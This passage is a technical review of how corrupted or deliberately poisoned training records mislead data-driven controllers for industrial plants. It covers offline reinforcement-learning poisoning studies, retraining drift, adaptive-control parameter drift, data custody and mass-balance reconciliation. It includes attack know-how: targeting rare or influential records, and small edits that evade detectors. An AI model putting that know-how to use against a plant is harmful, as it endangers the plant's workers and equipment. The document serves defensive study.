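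The paper describes the attack as hard to detect because the altered records are consistent with a valid linear system and the design program accepts them. Neither test uses knowledge of the plant. In the reactor simulation, the altered recording was far from the true one within a few samples, and the gap grew exponentially.

Checking whether the recorded plant looks unstable would not be enough to detect the shift, because the simulated reactor is unstable to begin with. The factors of the published model are about 1.22, 1.01, 0.60 and 0.42. After the shift they become −0.78, −0.99, −1.40 and −1.58. An engineer who expects an unstable reactor still sees one, and has to notice that its deviations now alternate in sign.

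Knowledge of the plant therefore protects against the universal version of the attack, in which every controller that stabilises the apparent plant fails on the real one, but it protects less against smaller shifts. Digge and colleagues show that below a magnitude of 2, at least one controller stabilises both plants, so failure is no longer guaranteed. But the design method may not pick that controller. For example, suppose the reactor's fastest-growing mode, which has a factor of 1.22, is shifted by −0.4, a fifth of the threshold. The mode now appears to shrink with an unremarkable factor of 0.82. If the engineer asks for slightly faster settling and the program brings the apparent factor down to 0.7, the real factor is 1.1 and the reactor runs away. To catch this from the records, somebody has to know that the reactor is unstable without control. Digge and colleagues also suggest, but did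 not test, that an attacker who targeted particular modes could succeed with much smaller changes.

A person or a program must also carry out the check. Digge and colleagues point out that engineers would normally notice inconsistent data while building a model, but data-driven control skips that step. Owners who skip it because their plant is hard to model are also the least able to say what the factors should be. No stability check would have detected the changes to the vehicle data of Ma and colleagues, because the recorded motion was genuine and only the rewards were wrong.

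### One per cent of the records

Two studies from 2025 tested offline reinforcement learning, mostly on simulated walking and running robots. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the error in a policy's estimated rewards. If the policy visits a condition C times as often as it appears in the training records, the bound grows in proportion to C. Over a sequence of l steps, the bound can grow with C to the power l, so if C is 2, five steps can multiply it by 32. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict the actual error, but it suggests that losing rare sequences of behaviour from the data would harm a learner most.

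The researchers therefore altered rare sequences. They changed 1% of the records, each by at most 5% of its size, and trained four learning methods on the altered data for three robots and a driving simulator. The average reward fell by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker first trained an agent on correct data and used it to decide which sequences mattered. With conservative Q-learning on one robot, Walker2D, the score fell from 3,132 to 438. The average loss on the driving task was smaller, at 68%.

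Three of the four methods include some form of caution about unrecorded actions, but this did not protect the learner. The fourth method, which only imitates the recorded actions, lost about as much as the others, so the damage does not depend on estimating rewards.

On Walker2D, increasing the share of altered records from 1% to 5% raised the loss only from 86% to 90%. An attacker who could see only 1% of the file still caused a loss of 70%. Since 1% was the smallest share tested and the damage was already near its maximum, the experiment doesn't show where the harm begins. GradCon, an anomaly detector that scores above 87% on other data, scored 12.5% at finding the altered records. Other detectors might do better.

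### Random and targeted corruption

Unlike random noise, an attacker chooses which records to change and in which direction. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) separates the effects of these choices on the same walking robot. One version of the corruption added random noise to random records. A second changed random records in harmful directions, a third aimed the harmful changes at influential records, and a fourth also made the largest changes to the most influential records. The table shows how much of its score each learner lost in the most damaging of seven settings, apparently one that changed 1% of the records.

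| Learner | Random noise | Harmful changes, random records | Harmful changes, influential records | Same, sized by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 15% | 43% | 75% | 82% |
| BCQ | 8% | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| BEAR | 9% | 45% | 80% | 85% |
| IQL | 2% | 11% | 27% | 33% |

For the first three learners, the most targeted corruption did five to eleven times as much damage as noise. Most of the increase came from choosing which records to corrupt and in what direction, and the final refinement added only a few points. Qiu and colleagues state that the refined version always beat the simpler one, but their results include a CQL setting where it did slightly worse. They also say the changes can evade detectors, but they report no detection test. The last learner, IQL, lost much less than the others, although it also started from the lowest score.

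Russo and Proutiere found the same contrast on the flexible transmission. Random noise of up to 20% in the recorded inputs barely affected how well the controller met its design goal, but their calculated changes had a strong effect. They did not report how many loops the noise made unstable.

Accidental corruption can still be harmful, because most instrument faults are not random noise. In the invented vessel, suppose each of 1,000 pressure readings, spread evenly over the range of feed rates, has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 bar. The errors largely cancel, and the fitted line is typically off by about 0.01 bar in the middle of the data and 0.03 bar at the ends. The gauge that read 0.4 bar low throughout had errors of the same size, but they were all in the same direction, so it put the vessel over its limit. The effect of a fouled gauge or a clipped tag is therefore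 closer to the "harmful changes" columns of the table than to the "random noise" column. If the fault appears only at high pressure, it also corrupts a particular set of records without an attacker choosing them.

Data from a physical plant support the distinction, though the models tested only raise alarms. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, contaminated the training data of 11 anomaly detectors, using recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. Adding modest random noise to up to 10% of the normal records barely changed the detectors' scores. Inserting real recordings of attacks, labelled as normal operation and equal in number to 1% of the training data, lowered them much more. A nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and a neural network's fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The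 researchers had picked these recordings at random, so the harm came from what the records contained.

Four of the simpler detectors lost less than 0.07 even in their worst case. Choosing attack recordings that resembled normal operation often did less harm than choosing at random, but Ozbek and colleagues warn that their selection rule was crude and that a properly optimised choice could do more harm.

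### From robots and small models to plants

None of these experiments trained a controller on corrupted records and then ran it on a full process-industry simulator or a physical plant. The batch reactor is closest in subject, but it is a four-state linear model. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, but attacked the running plant rather than the training records. The SWaT study used real plant data and corrupted training records but had no controller. A study that combines all of these may exist, but the figures in this section come from other settings and need adapting before they are applied to an industrial plant.

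The robot results probably overstate how suddenly a plant would fail. A walking robot's policy moves the joints directly, and one bad step can end the run and lose all later reward. A supervisory controller has stable local loops beneath it, and plant processes are slower, so operators have time to intervene. A 90% loss of reward on Walker2D therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a vessel exceeds its safe operating limit.

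Reward is also the wrong measure here, because a plant beyond its limit may be producing more than ever, while a robot that loses reward is visibly failing. None of the robot or linear-model experiments counted how often the controller crossed a fixed limit on a physical variable, which is what a plant owner most needs to know. The vehicle experiment came closer by measuring where the controller settled, and it needed one of the smallest changes.

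In other respects, controllers trained on plant data may be easier to mislead. Plant archives consist mostly of steady operation, so the rare sequences that Zhou and colleagues found so important are even rarer there. A longer archive offers limited protection. Under the upper bound of Ma and colleagues, the average change per record is the same for a file of 400 records as for one of 4 million. An attacker must alter more records in the larger file, but a script can do that, and a faulty gauge can corrupt as many without an attacker.

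The linear results apply best to a plant running near one operating point, where a linear model is a fair approximation. Real valves saturate, so a loop that diverges exponentially in the linear model will usually end in large swings or with a valve fully open. Historian data will often lack measurements of some states. This undercuts the proof by Digge and colleagues, which assumes that every state is measured, but it also leaves the defender with fewer variables to check against each other.

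The percentage of the archive that is corrupted is a poor guide to the risk, because only some of the records determine the target. In the vessel example, only 5% of the archive had false readings, and none was wrong by more than about 3%. These were enough to send the controller past the limit because they were the only records at high feed.

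## Why can a controller that keeps learning drift further?

The learners in those experiments each trained once, on a fixed file. Plant owners often have reason to retrain a controller, because catalysts age, heat exchangers foul and the old model stops matching the equipment. After the first retraining, the controller's own targets determine which conditions the historian records, and the next version learns from those records. Google's cooling controller gathered most of its training examples after its launch, presumably from equipment it was already running.

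### How an error passes from one version to the next

Suppose a reactor's thermocouple reads 2 °C low, so a controller trained on its readings sets the temperature 2 °C too high. Suppose also that running too hot bakes a crust of coke onto the thermocouple, which makes it read lower still, by r degrees for every degree of excess. If e_k is the error in the target chosen by version k, then

e_{k+1} = 2 + r e_k

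With r = 0.5, successive versions are 2, 3 and 3.5 °C too hot, and the error levels off at 4 °C, twice the original fault. For r below 1, the limit is 2/(1 − r), so r = 0.9 gives 20 °C. With r = 1.2, the errors are 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7 °C, and keep growing until something else stops the plant. If a technician removes the original 2 °C fault, the error halves at each retraining when r is 0.5, but when r is above 1, any error left after the repair starts growing again.

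Corruption confined to the training data is more likely to correct itself, because accurate new records gradually outnumber the bad old ones. But the new records have to cover the conditions that the old ones misstate. If the old records make high feed look safer than it is, the controller will try high feed, and readings from an accurate gauge will reveal the error. Such errors tend to be short-lived, but the vessel may pass its limit before they are discovered. If the old records make high feed look more dangerous than it is, the controller will avoid it and never collect the records that would correct the mistake, which can reduce production for years.

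Deliberate tampering can also do more harm when learning continues. An attacker can observe how earlier changes affected the learner and adapt the attack (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019, *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*).

### Why steady operation makes a small gauge error large

Retraining can also go wrong when the new records contain too little variation. Suppose a controller is estimating a process gain θ. The input is a distance φ from its reference value, so the output changes by θφ, and the gauge adds a constant error b. After each reading, the controller corrects its estimate θ̂ by a small step γ times φ times the difference between reading and prediction:

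θ̂ ← θ̂ + γ φ (θφ + b − θ̂φ)

The corrections stop when the bracket is zero, which happens at

θ̂ = θ + b/φ

With a gauge error of b = 0.1, the estimate is wrong by 0.1 when φ is 1, but by 1.0 when the plant stays closer to its reference value and φ is 0.1. If the true gain is 0.5 and the gauge reads 0.1 low, the estimate at φ = 0.1 ends at −0.5, and the controller will push the process the wrong way.

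The larger error also takes longer to appear. Each correction removes a share γφ² of the remaining distance, so with γ = 0.1 the estimate needs roughly 10 readings to cover most of that distance at φ = 1, and roughly 1,000 at φ = 0.1. A short trial could miss the error, and comparing the prediction with the gauge will miss it too, as with any persistent error. It becomes visible only when the input changes. If φ moves from 0.1 to 1, the prediction is 0.9 above the reading.

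### What happened in adaptive control

Engineers encountered this problem in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while they run, decades before anyone trained a controller on data from a plant historian. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), flight control motivated the early work in the 1950s, because an aircraft with fixed control settings could fly well only in a narrow range of conditions. By about 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable.

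The proofs relied on assumptions that real equipment breaks. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed to two of them. Every physical system has fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out, and no plant is free of disturbances, even if they are as small as the hum from the mains supply. The adaptation rules multiplied the control error by a measured signal and integrated the product. If a disturbance puts an oscillation of the same frequency into both signals, with amplitudes a and c and a phase difference ψ, the product has a constant part, and the parameter moves by

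½ a c t cos ψ

plus terms that stay bounded. The first term grows with time t for as long as the disturbance lasts. In one simulation the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation while a gain in the controller kept drifting, until the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, could have this effect, and concluded that engineers could not rely on the existing algorithms in practice.

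Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the drift to wind-up, in which an integrator keeps accumulating an error that it cannot remove. A simple case shows why it may never stop. A constant disturbance v pushes a variable x away from its target, the controller pushes back with strength kx, and the adaptation rule raises k at a rate γx². In a plant that simply accumulates the two pushes, x settles near v/k. This is never quite zero, so k keeps rising:

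k³ ≈ 3γv²t

If the disturbance is halved, k still reaches any given value but takes four times as long. A high k would be harmless in this idealised plant, but a real valve responds with a delay, so the controller reacts to old information, and the loop oscillates if k is high enough. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this kind of slow instability as a new phenomenon, absent from feedback systems with fixed parameters.

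Drift can also produce sudden bursts of bad control between long quiet periods. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, analysed this behaviour, and Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with a plant that has one input and one output. With invented numbers, let the next output be 0.9 times the present output plus the input, and let the target be 1. The controller sets the input to θ₂ minus θ₁ times the present output, so

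y_{k+1} = (0.9 − θ₁) y_k + θ₂

The output can rest exactly on target for any pair (θ₁, θ₂) with θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.1. While the plant sits there, its records can't be used to distinguish (0.9, 1.0) from (1.8, 1.9). After a disturbance, the deviation disappears in one step with the first pair, but with the second it changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 10% each time. Once θ₁ drifts past 1.9, deviations grow.

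The resulting oscillation supplies the varied data that the quiet period lacked. The estimates move to a better pair, the output settles, and the drift can start again. The burst therefore corrects itself in the equations, but a plant may cross its safe operating limit or trip first.

A reviewer of Anderson's paper remarked that the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich avoid bursting. But the problem does not seem limited to a few designs. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms*, presented a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation methods when the data are not varied enough, and Fradkov himself, writing with Annaswamy, takes a similarly general view. Neural networks have a related weakness. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that without varied inputs, their weights may drift to very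 large values and make the controller react too strongly.

### The remedies and their costs

The usual remedies either restrict the learning rule or make the data more varied. The table shows how they affect the gain estimate from before. The true gain is 2.0, the estimate starts at 1.0, and the plant runs steadily at φ = 0.1.

| Remedy | Final estimate if the gauge reads 0.1 high | Final estimate if the gauge is sound |
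|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Dead zone of 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Projection, with a ceiling of 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Excitation, input swings by ±1 | 2.01 | 2.0 |

A dead zone stops the learning whenever the gap between the reading and the prediction is below a threshold. This prevents the controller from fitting small errors, but it also preserves any wrong estimate that produces only a small gap, as the second column of results shows. The estimate in the first column is correct only by luck, because a gauge that read 0.1 low would have left it at 1.0. Engineers need to know how large the errors can be to choose the threshold, but *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* notes that this is often unknown. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) adds that a dead zone alone guarantees robustness only for limited disturbances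 and starting conditions.

Leakage, or sigma-modification, subtracts a small multiple σ of the estimate at every update. This stops the estimate from drifting without limit, and according to *DADS*, leakage is the only modification of the learning rule that does not require a known bound on the parameter. However, it biases the estimate towards zero. In the table, the controller learns only half the plant's true gain even with a perfect gauge. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) lists two other weaknesses: poor transient behaviour and a remaining control error whose size depends on the unknown parameter. A variant called e-modification makes the leakage proportional to the control error, so that it fades as control improves. This removes the bias when the data are good, but in the gain example the control error can also reach zero at the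 wrong estimate, and the leakage then stops there.

Projection keeps the estimate inside a permitted range. It does not impair control when the gauge is sound and the range is right, but a drifting estimate can stay at the edge of the range indefinitely, so the controller has to be safe to run with the estimate there. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in pressure-control experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for choosing the bound. One method it mentions is to run several experiments without projection and see how far the parameters move. On a hazardous process, an engineering calculation would be a better way to set the bound.

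Excitation means moving the input on purpose. If φ varies, the final error of the estimate is b times the average of φ divided by the average of φ², so swings of ±1 reduce it from 1.0 to 0.01. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a general form of this result, in which the variation must be large compared with the disturbance. They also describe Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control, that a controller must probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable, and that too much of either harms the other. Probing lowers product quality and uses energy, and near a safe operating limit it reduces the remaining margin. It also can't correct the error caused by a gauge that registers only half of every change, because the estimate is then half the true gain however far the input moves.

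Another option is to stop learning once control is good enough. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested this on a half-metre aluminium beam. One shaker vibrated the beam at 20 Hz, and an adaptive controller used a second shaker to cancel the motion. When the controller kept learning after it had suppressed the vibration, its parameters drifted and the vibration returned. A simple rule that froze the parameters once the recent average vibration fell below a threshold kept them bounded and maintained good control. The researchers had tuned their simulation to provoke drift, but drift also occurred on the real beam.

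The rule measures success with the same sensor that the controller uses. On the beam, a filter removed any constant sensor error, which is reasonable when only the vibration matters. A pressure controller can't discard the constant part of its reading, because the limit applies to that part. A gauge that reads low could therefore make control look excellent and cause the rule to freeze a dangerous target.

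### When the policy changes the plant

Research on performative reinforcement learning studies the retraining loop directly. "Performative" means that the policy in use changes the rewards and behaviour of the system it controls, as well as the selection of records. The usual examples are recommendation systems, which change what their users like. Industrial analogues include the coked thermocouple and a heat exchanger that fouls faster at the temperatures the controller tends to set.

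The aim in this setting is a performatively stable policy, one that is optimal for the system as changed by the policy itself. Retraining on data from such a policy gives the same policy again. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) assumed that an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the records in every round. They proved that a corruption-resistant retraining method still ends near a stable policy. Their bound on the distance from it has a term proportional to √ε, plus terms unrelated to corruption. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would halve the √ε term.

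The proof requires the system to respond only moderately to changes in the policy, which plays the same role as keeping r below 1 in the reactor example. The proof also requires every action to keep appearing in the data, so each new policy includes some random exploration. This exploration is another case of excitation, and a plant owner could not allow it for actions that would break a limit.

In the experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 64 cells, and the reward in each cell depended on how often the previous policy had used it. With 1% of the records corrupted, ordinary retraining kept oscillating from one version to the next, and larger false rewards produced larger swings. The size of the false rewards had almost no effect on the robust method. Both methods did worse as the corrupted share increased.

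These results measure how much successive policies differ, so a smooth curve shows that retraining has settled, but not that it has settled on the right policy. The theory also requires that less than half of each batch is corrupt, but a faulty gauge corrupts every reading it supplies. Retraining on those readings could converge smoothly to a target beyond the limit.

### Rules for retraining

Plants that retrain their controllers at intervals, rather than continuously, can check each version before it takes control. Three common precautions are frozen reference data, approval gates and rollback. None of the experiments above tested them against corrupted records, so the argument for them is based on how the loop works.

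Frozen reference data are records that engineers verify once and then keep out of retraining. The best records come from periods just after calibration and from tests in which staff deliberately changed the plant's operating conditions. Each new version of the controller needs to be compared with this fixed reference because small changes can add up. Suppose a rule accepts any version that raises the feed target by no more than 0.5 t/h over its predecessor. Twelve monthly retrainings could take the vessel in the earlier example from 97 to 103 t/h, and its true pressure to 12.3 bar, without breaking the rule. A cap on the total change from the last independently verified version would prevent this.

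The reference set goes out of date when engineers change the catalyst or replace a pump, and a correct new version may then fail the comparison. It also can't reveal a gauge error that was already present when engineers recorded the set. Updating the set should require the same evidence as creating it, because automatic updates would let the set drift too.

An approval gate holds back a new version until somebody accepts it. The reviewer needs to see which targets the old and new versions would choose under the same fixed list of conditions, not just their average accuracy. The reviewer also needs to see the range of the new records, because the b/φ result gives a reason to skip retraining if the plant's operating conditions barely changed during the month. A recent calibration by an independent method is stronger evidence than agreement with the live gauge. These reviews take staff time,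 and people who approve a harmless update every week may stop looking closely.

Rollback restores an earlier version when a new one performs badly. It removes the new policy but leaves the records it was trained on in the historian, so the next scheduled retraining can reproduce the fault. To prevent that, the plant has to store each version with its training data and settings, and mark every record with the version that was in control at the time. Engineers can then suspend retraining and exclude records from the suspect period.

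The most recent version that seemed to work may be the wrong one to restore. If a gauge began to drift in March and someone noticed in September, every version trained in between is suspect, and the February version may no longer suit the plant. Fixed targets from an engineering calculation, held by ordinary local loops, are a safer fallback while staff repair the gauge. The change back should be gradual, because a sudden jump in several targets can upset the process. Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and a monitor that retrains on the same records may learn to treat the drift as normal.

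## Can corrupted records be found before training?

Engineers can find many corrupted records before training, but no check that uses only the file can find all of them. Each check compares the records with something else, such as an earlier copy, a plausible range, a second instrument or the conservation of mass. The check works only if the fault or attacker has not also affected what the records are compared with.

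### Custody of the file

Custody covers who can change a record and what evidence a change leaves. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends protecting training data with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one reading changes the code. A signature ties the hash to a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't replace both the file and its hash undetected.

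Under this scheme, the owner signs the original data, and anyone who revises them signs the revision. A ledger stores each change as a new entry and keeps the old entries. The owner verifies the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

For plants, CISA adds that owners should know where their training data are stored, who can modify them, and how an AI vendor gets access, especially from the cloud or from abroad. It prefers designs that push data out of the control network through one-way transfers and audited staging areas, so that training doesn't open a path into the plant. But the exported copy is easier to reach than the original, so it makes sense to sign the data before export.

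A valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. If the gauge read 0.4 bar low, the file with the low readings will still have a valid signature, as will a file whose data was compressed or clipped before signing. A signature added today also can't show whether a record was changed earlier, and a plant that starts signing this year may still train on ten years of unsigned records. Even so, custody is the best defence against later tampering, because it works even when the false values look plausible.

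The settings that define what the numbers mean need the same protection. NSA warns about missing or altered metadata, the descriptions stored with the data. In a historian, one wrong unit label can misstate years of readings without changing any stored number.

### Ranges, rates and calibrations

The easiest checks to run on the values themselves are range and rate limits. A range check flags a vessel pressure of 170 bar, and a rate check flags a jump of 3 bar in one second. Together they catch most unit errors, broken wires and electrical spikes.

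Range and rate checks would miss the fault in the earlier vessel example, where the records above 90 t/h contained only half the true pressure rise. At 97 t/h the record shows 11.35 bar instead of the true 11.7, and a range check would accept it because both are ordinary pressures for that vessel. A rate check would accept it too, because halving the rise makes the recorded pressure change more slowly.

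Statistical anomaly detectors are meant to find subtler irregularities, and the NSA recommends using them to remove suspicious points before training. Like the three-standard-deviation rule, this approach can delete valid readings near a limit. It may also miss careful tampering, as GradCon missed most of the altered robot data. It is safer to flag unusual records and have someone look for a physical cause.

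The NSA also suggests that slow changes in the data are probably natural drift and abrupt ones are probably an attack. This is a weak guide for plant records. A fouling gauge corrupts them slowly, a technician who fits a transmitter with a different range changes them overnight, and an attacker may alter them gradually.

Calibration records are stronger evidence because they come from comparing the instrument with a trusted reference. Technicians normally record the instrument's error before and after adjusting it. Suppose a pressure gauge was correct after its calibration in January and read 0.4 bar low a year later. It may have drifted steadily, or it may have shifted by the full 0.4 bar at any point in the year. Without other evidence, engineers should treat any reading from that year as possibly 0.4 bar low, which is more than the vessel's 0.3 bar margin.

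The calibration also has to cover the range of the recorded readings and all the equipment that produced them. A check at 8 bar reveals little about readings at 12 bar, and a transmitter can pass a bench test even when the tap that connects it to the vessel is plugged.

### Comparing two instruments

When two gauges measure the same pressure, engineers can compare their entire histories without touching the plant. If each gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14 bar. A single difference of 0.4 bar is suspicious, and an average difference of 0.4 bar over a month is very hard to explain by chance.

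The average difference between two gauges over the whole archive can still hide a dangerous fault. In the vessel example, an accurate second gauge would differ from the first by less than 0.01 bar on average, but if engineers sorted the differences by feed rate, they would see the gap grow from zero at 90 t/h to 0.35 bar at 97 t/h.

A disagreement between two gauges shows that one is wrong but not which one. A third gauge allows a majority vote, provided the gauges don't share a tap or a faulty calibration reference. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, such as those for vibration or temperature, and against their own senses. Different kinds of instrument also help in checking records because they are less likely to fail in the same way.

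### Mass and energy balances

Most flows in a plant have only one meter, but conservation of mass links the readings of different meters, because the mass entering a steadily running unit must equal the mass leaving it. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) reviews methods for testing measurements against this principle.

Let y be the list of measured flows, x the true flows and e the errors, so that y = x + e. V is the covariance matrix of the errors. For independent meters, it has the squared standard deviation of each meter's error on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix A has one row for each balance, with 1 for a stream that enters the unit, −1 for one that leaves, and 0 for the rest. The true flows satisfy Ax = 0.

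Data reconciliation finds the smallest adjustment to the measurements that makes them balance, allowing larger adjustments for less precise meters:

minimise (y − x)′V⁻¹(y − x) subject to Ax = 0

The prime means that rows and columns change places. The solution is

x̂ = y − VA′(AVA′)⁻¹Ay

The imbalance in the raw measurements is r = Ay, and its covariance is AVA′ if the meters have only random errors. The test statistic is

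T = r′(AVA′)⁻¹r

If the errors are normally distributed, T follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent balances. A large T indicates a gross error, which is one too large to be explained by ordinary noise.

Suppose a pipe splits in two, and the meters read 100 t/h in and 60 and 36 t/h out, each with a standard deviation of 1 t/h. The imbalance is r = 100 − 60 − 36 = 4, and its variance is AVA′ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so T = r²/AVA′ = 16/3 = 5.33. With one balance, random errors alone would push T above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test flags an error.

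It can't locate the error. Reconciliation moves each reading by 1.33 t/h, to 98.67, 61.33 and 37.33, and all three adjustments are equally surprising. Tamhane and Mah show that this always happens when there is only one balance, even if some meters are more precise than others. A less precise meter gets a larger adjustment, but a larger one was also expected.

A second balance can break the tie. If the smaller outlet stream passes through another meter further along, which reads 40 t/h, T rises to 9.6, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two balances. The measurement test, which Mah and Tamhane proposed in 1982, divides a measure of each meter's adjustment by its expected standard deviation. The table gives the absolute values of the results.

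| Meter | Reading (t/h) | Score with one balance | Score with two balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet | 100 | 2.31 | 1.26 |
| Larger outlet | 60 | 2.31 | 1.26 |
| Smaller outlet | 36 | 2.31 | 3.10 |
| Further along the smaller outlet | 40 | Not used | 2.07 |

With two balances, only the meter reading 36 t/h exceeds the test's threshold of about 2.39. Engineers should then remove that reading and reconcile the rest, which gives 40 t/h for the stream. If they reconcile without removing it, they get 99.2, 60.8, 38.4 and 38.4 t/h. These values balance exactly, but the bad reading has shifted the values from the three good meters, so a controller trained on them would still learn from incorrect data.

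### What a balance test can miss

A mass balance check misses errors that leave the balance unchanged. If the true flows are 100 t/h in and 60 and 40 t/h out, and a scaling mistake raises all three readings by 10%, the recorded values are 110, 66 and 44 t/h, and the imbalance is still zero. The errors also cancel if the inlet meter and one outlet meter both read 4 t/h low.

In one of Tamhane and Mah's examples, a unit has two streams in and two out, each containing three chemical components. The total mass balance gives every meter a score of only 0.625, well within ordinary noise. Testing the three component balances together instead gives a T of 8.46, above the threshold of 7.81, and the measurement test points to two of the four meters. Each component balance still looks normal on its own because the errors in the two suspect flows roughly cancel, so an engineer checking the balances one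 at a time would approve the data.

Checking whether results are physically possible also helps to locate a fault. In another example, an ammonia plant recycles unreacted gas and purges a small share of it. The tests detected an error, and two hydrogen meters tied for the highest score. Ignoring either reading reduced T from 15.78 to 0.29. But without the reading from inside the recycle loop, reconciliation produced an impossible hydrogen flow of −273 moles per second in that stream. The feed meter was therefore probably the faulty one. It read 89 moles per second, while the rest of the data implied about 98.

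When Tamhane and Mah left out three equations describing how the gas splits at the purge, every test passed. That left 14 equations for 13 unmeasured quantities, so there was almost nothing to check the meters against, and the only sign of trouble was a negative purge flow. A passed test is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many independent balances it used.

A test can also fail because of a leak, a pipe missing from the equations, or a tank that was filling at the time. A filling tank is a less likely cause in plant archives, which consist mostly of steady operation. Testing every hour at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year even if the meters were sound, so engineers need to use a stricter threshold or flag only imbalances that persist.

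Averaging makes persistent errors easier to find. In the pipe example, a single set of readings would reveal a 3 t/h error in one meter about four times in ten. If random errors were independent from hour to hour, averages over 24 hours would reveal a 1 t/h error about eight times in ten. Tamhane and Mah caution that successive plant measurements are usually correlated, which makes averages less precise than this calculation assumes. Another method, the cumulative-sum chart, adds up successive deviations to detect small persistent errors. Schoenenberger (2015) assessed such charts on flow and suspended-solids measurements from a simulated wastewater plant.

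A mass balance does not include pressure, which is the variable with the limit in the vessel example. Other physical relationships can sometimes check it. If the vessel holds boiling water, its temperature determines its pressure. At a true pressure of 12.4 bar absolute, the water is about 2.6 °C hotter than it would be at 11.7 bar, a difference that a good thermometer can detect. For a vessel full of gas, engineers might have no comparable relationship and would need a second gauge.

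### Why no detector can be certain

Even better statistical methods can't detect all corruption. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves three limits on what can be concluded from data that an attacker may have changed. The proofs assume a linear plant without measurement noise. The recorded inputs are genuine and some recorded outputs are in protected storage, but an attacker may have changed the other outputs in any way. The owner knows which outputs are protected but not whether an attack took place.

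The first limit is that no detector working from the dataset alone can determine with certainty whether somebody altered it. The proof constructs a different plant whose altered records are identical to the genuine records of the first plant. The vessel illustrates the idea, although the theorem covers linear plants and the vessel's pressure response bends at 90 t/h. Its corrupted archive shows the pressure rising by 0.05 bar per t/h above 90 t/h, instead of the true 0.10. A second vessel whose pressure really does rise by 0.05 would produce an identical file from unaltered records. At 104 t/h the first vessel is at 12.4 bar and the second at 11.7, but a detector given only the file must return the same result for both.

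Knowing that the attacker changed at most one output doesn't help, because the proof requires only one changed output. Extra sensors don't help either if nobody knows how their readings should relate to each other. The theorem rules out only certainty, so a detector can still catch careless attacks and most instrument faults.

The second limit is that unprotected records cannot improve the best worst-case guarantee an engineer can achieve for a controller, meaning its performance on the least favourable plant that fits the data. Tampering could explain every disagreement between a plant and the unprotected records, so those records cannot rule out any plant that fits the protected ones.

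Unprotected data still has practical value. The result depends on alterations of unlimited size by an attacker with complete knowledge of the plant, a level of knowledge that Shinohara and colleagues call unrealistic. If engineers could show that no stored pressure was wrong by more than 0.2 bar, the records would rule out many possible plants. Most unprotected archives are also largely free of tampering, and discarding them would reduce performance. But an owner who trains on them can't claim a guarantee against arbitrary tampering.

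The third limit is the most important for safe operation. If a variable has a hard limit and its stored record is unprotected, no design based only on the file can guarantee that the controller will keep the variable within its hard limit. The proof assumes some mild conditions, including that the protected outputs reveal the plant's full state, and constructs a plant that fits the file but is already beyond the hard limit when the controller takes over. The file can't rule out that the real plant is like this. The result concerns only what stored data can prove, since a trustworthy live gauge would reveal such a violation at once.

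Shinohara and colleagues simulated a pole balanced on a moving cart. They protected the records of the cart's position and the pole's angle, but altered the record of the cart's speed. A DeePC controller that used all the records lost control in all 20 trials. Another that used only the protected records followed its targets well, but exceeded the speed limit because it had no trustworthy data about speed.

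### Assumptions that avoid the limits

Every way around these results uses information from outside the suspect records. The table lists four, along with the conditions under which each could fail on a plant.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Protected channels | Guarantees for the outputs they record | The gauge was wrong before its readings entered protected storage |
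| Known measurement structure | Comparison of readings that must be related | The attacker or fault changes enough of them consistently |
| Known clean interval | A reference for judging the remaining records | The interval is too short or contains no operation near the limit |
| Trusted live measurements | Comparison of old records with the plant's present behaviour | The live gauge has the same fault |

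Even when some channels are protected, the owner also needs one of the other three kinds of information to find tampering in the rest.

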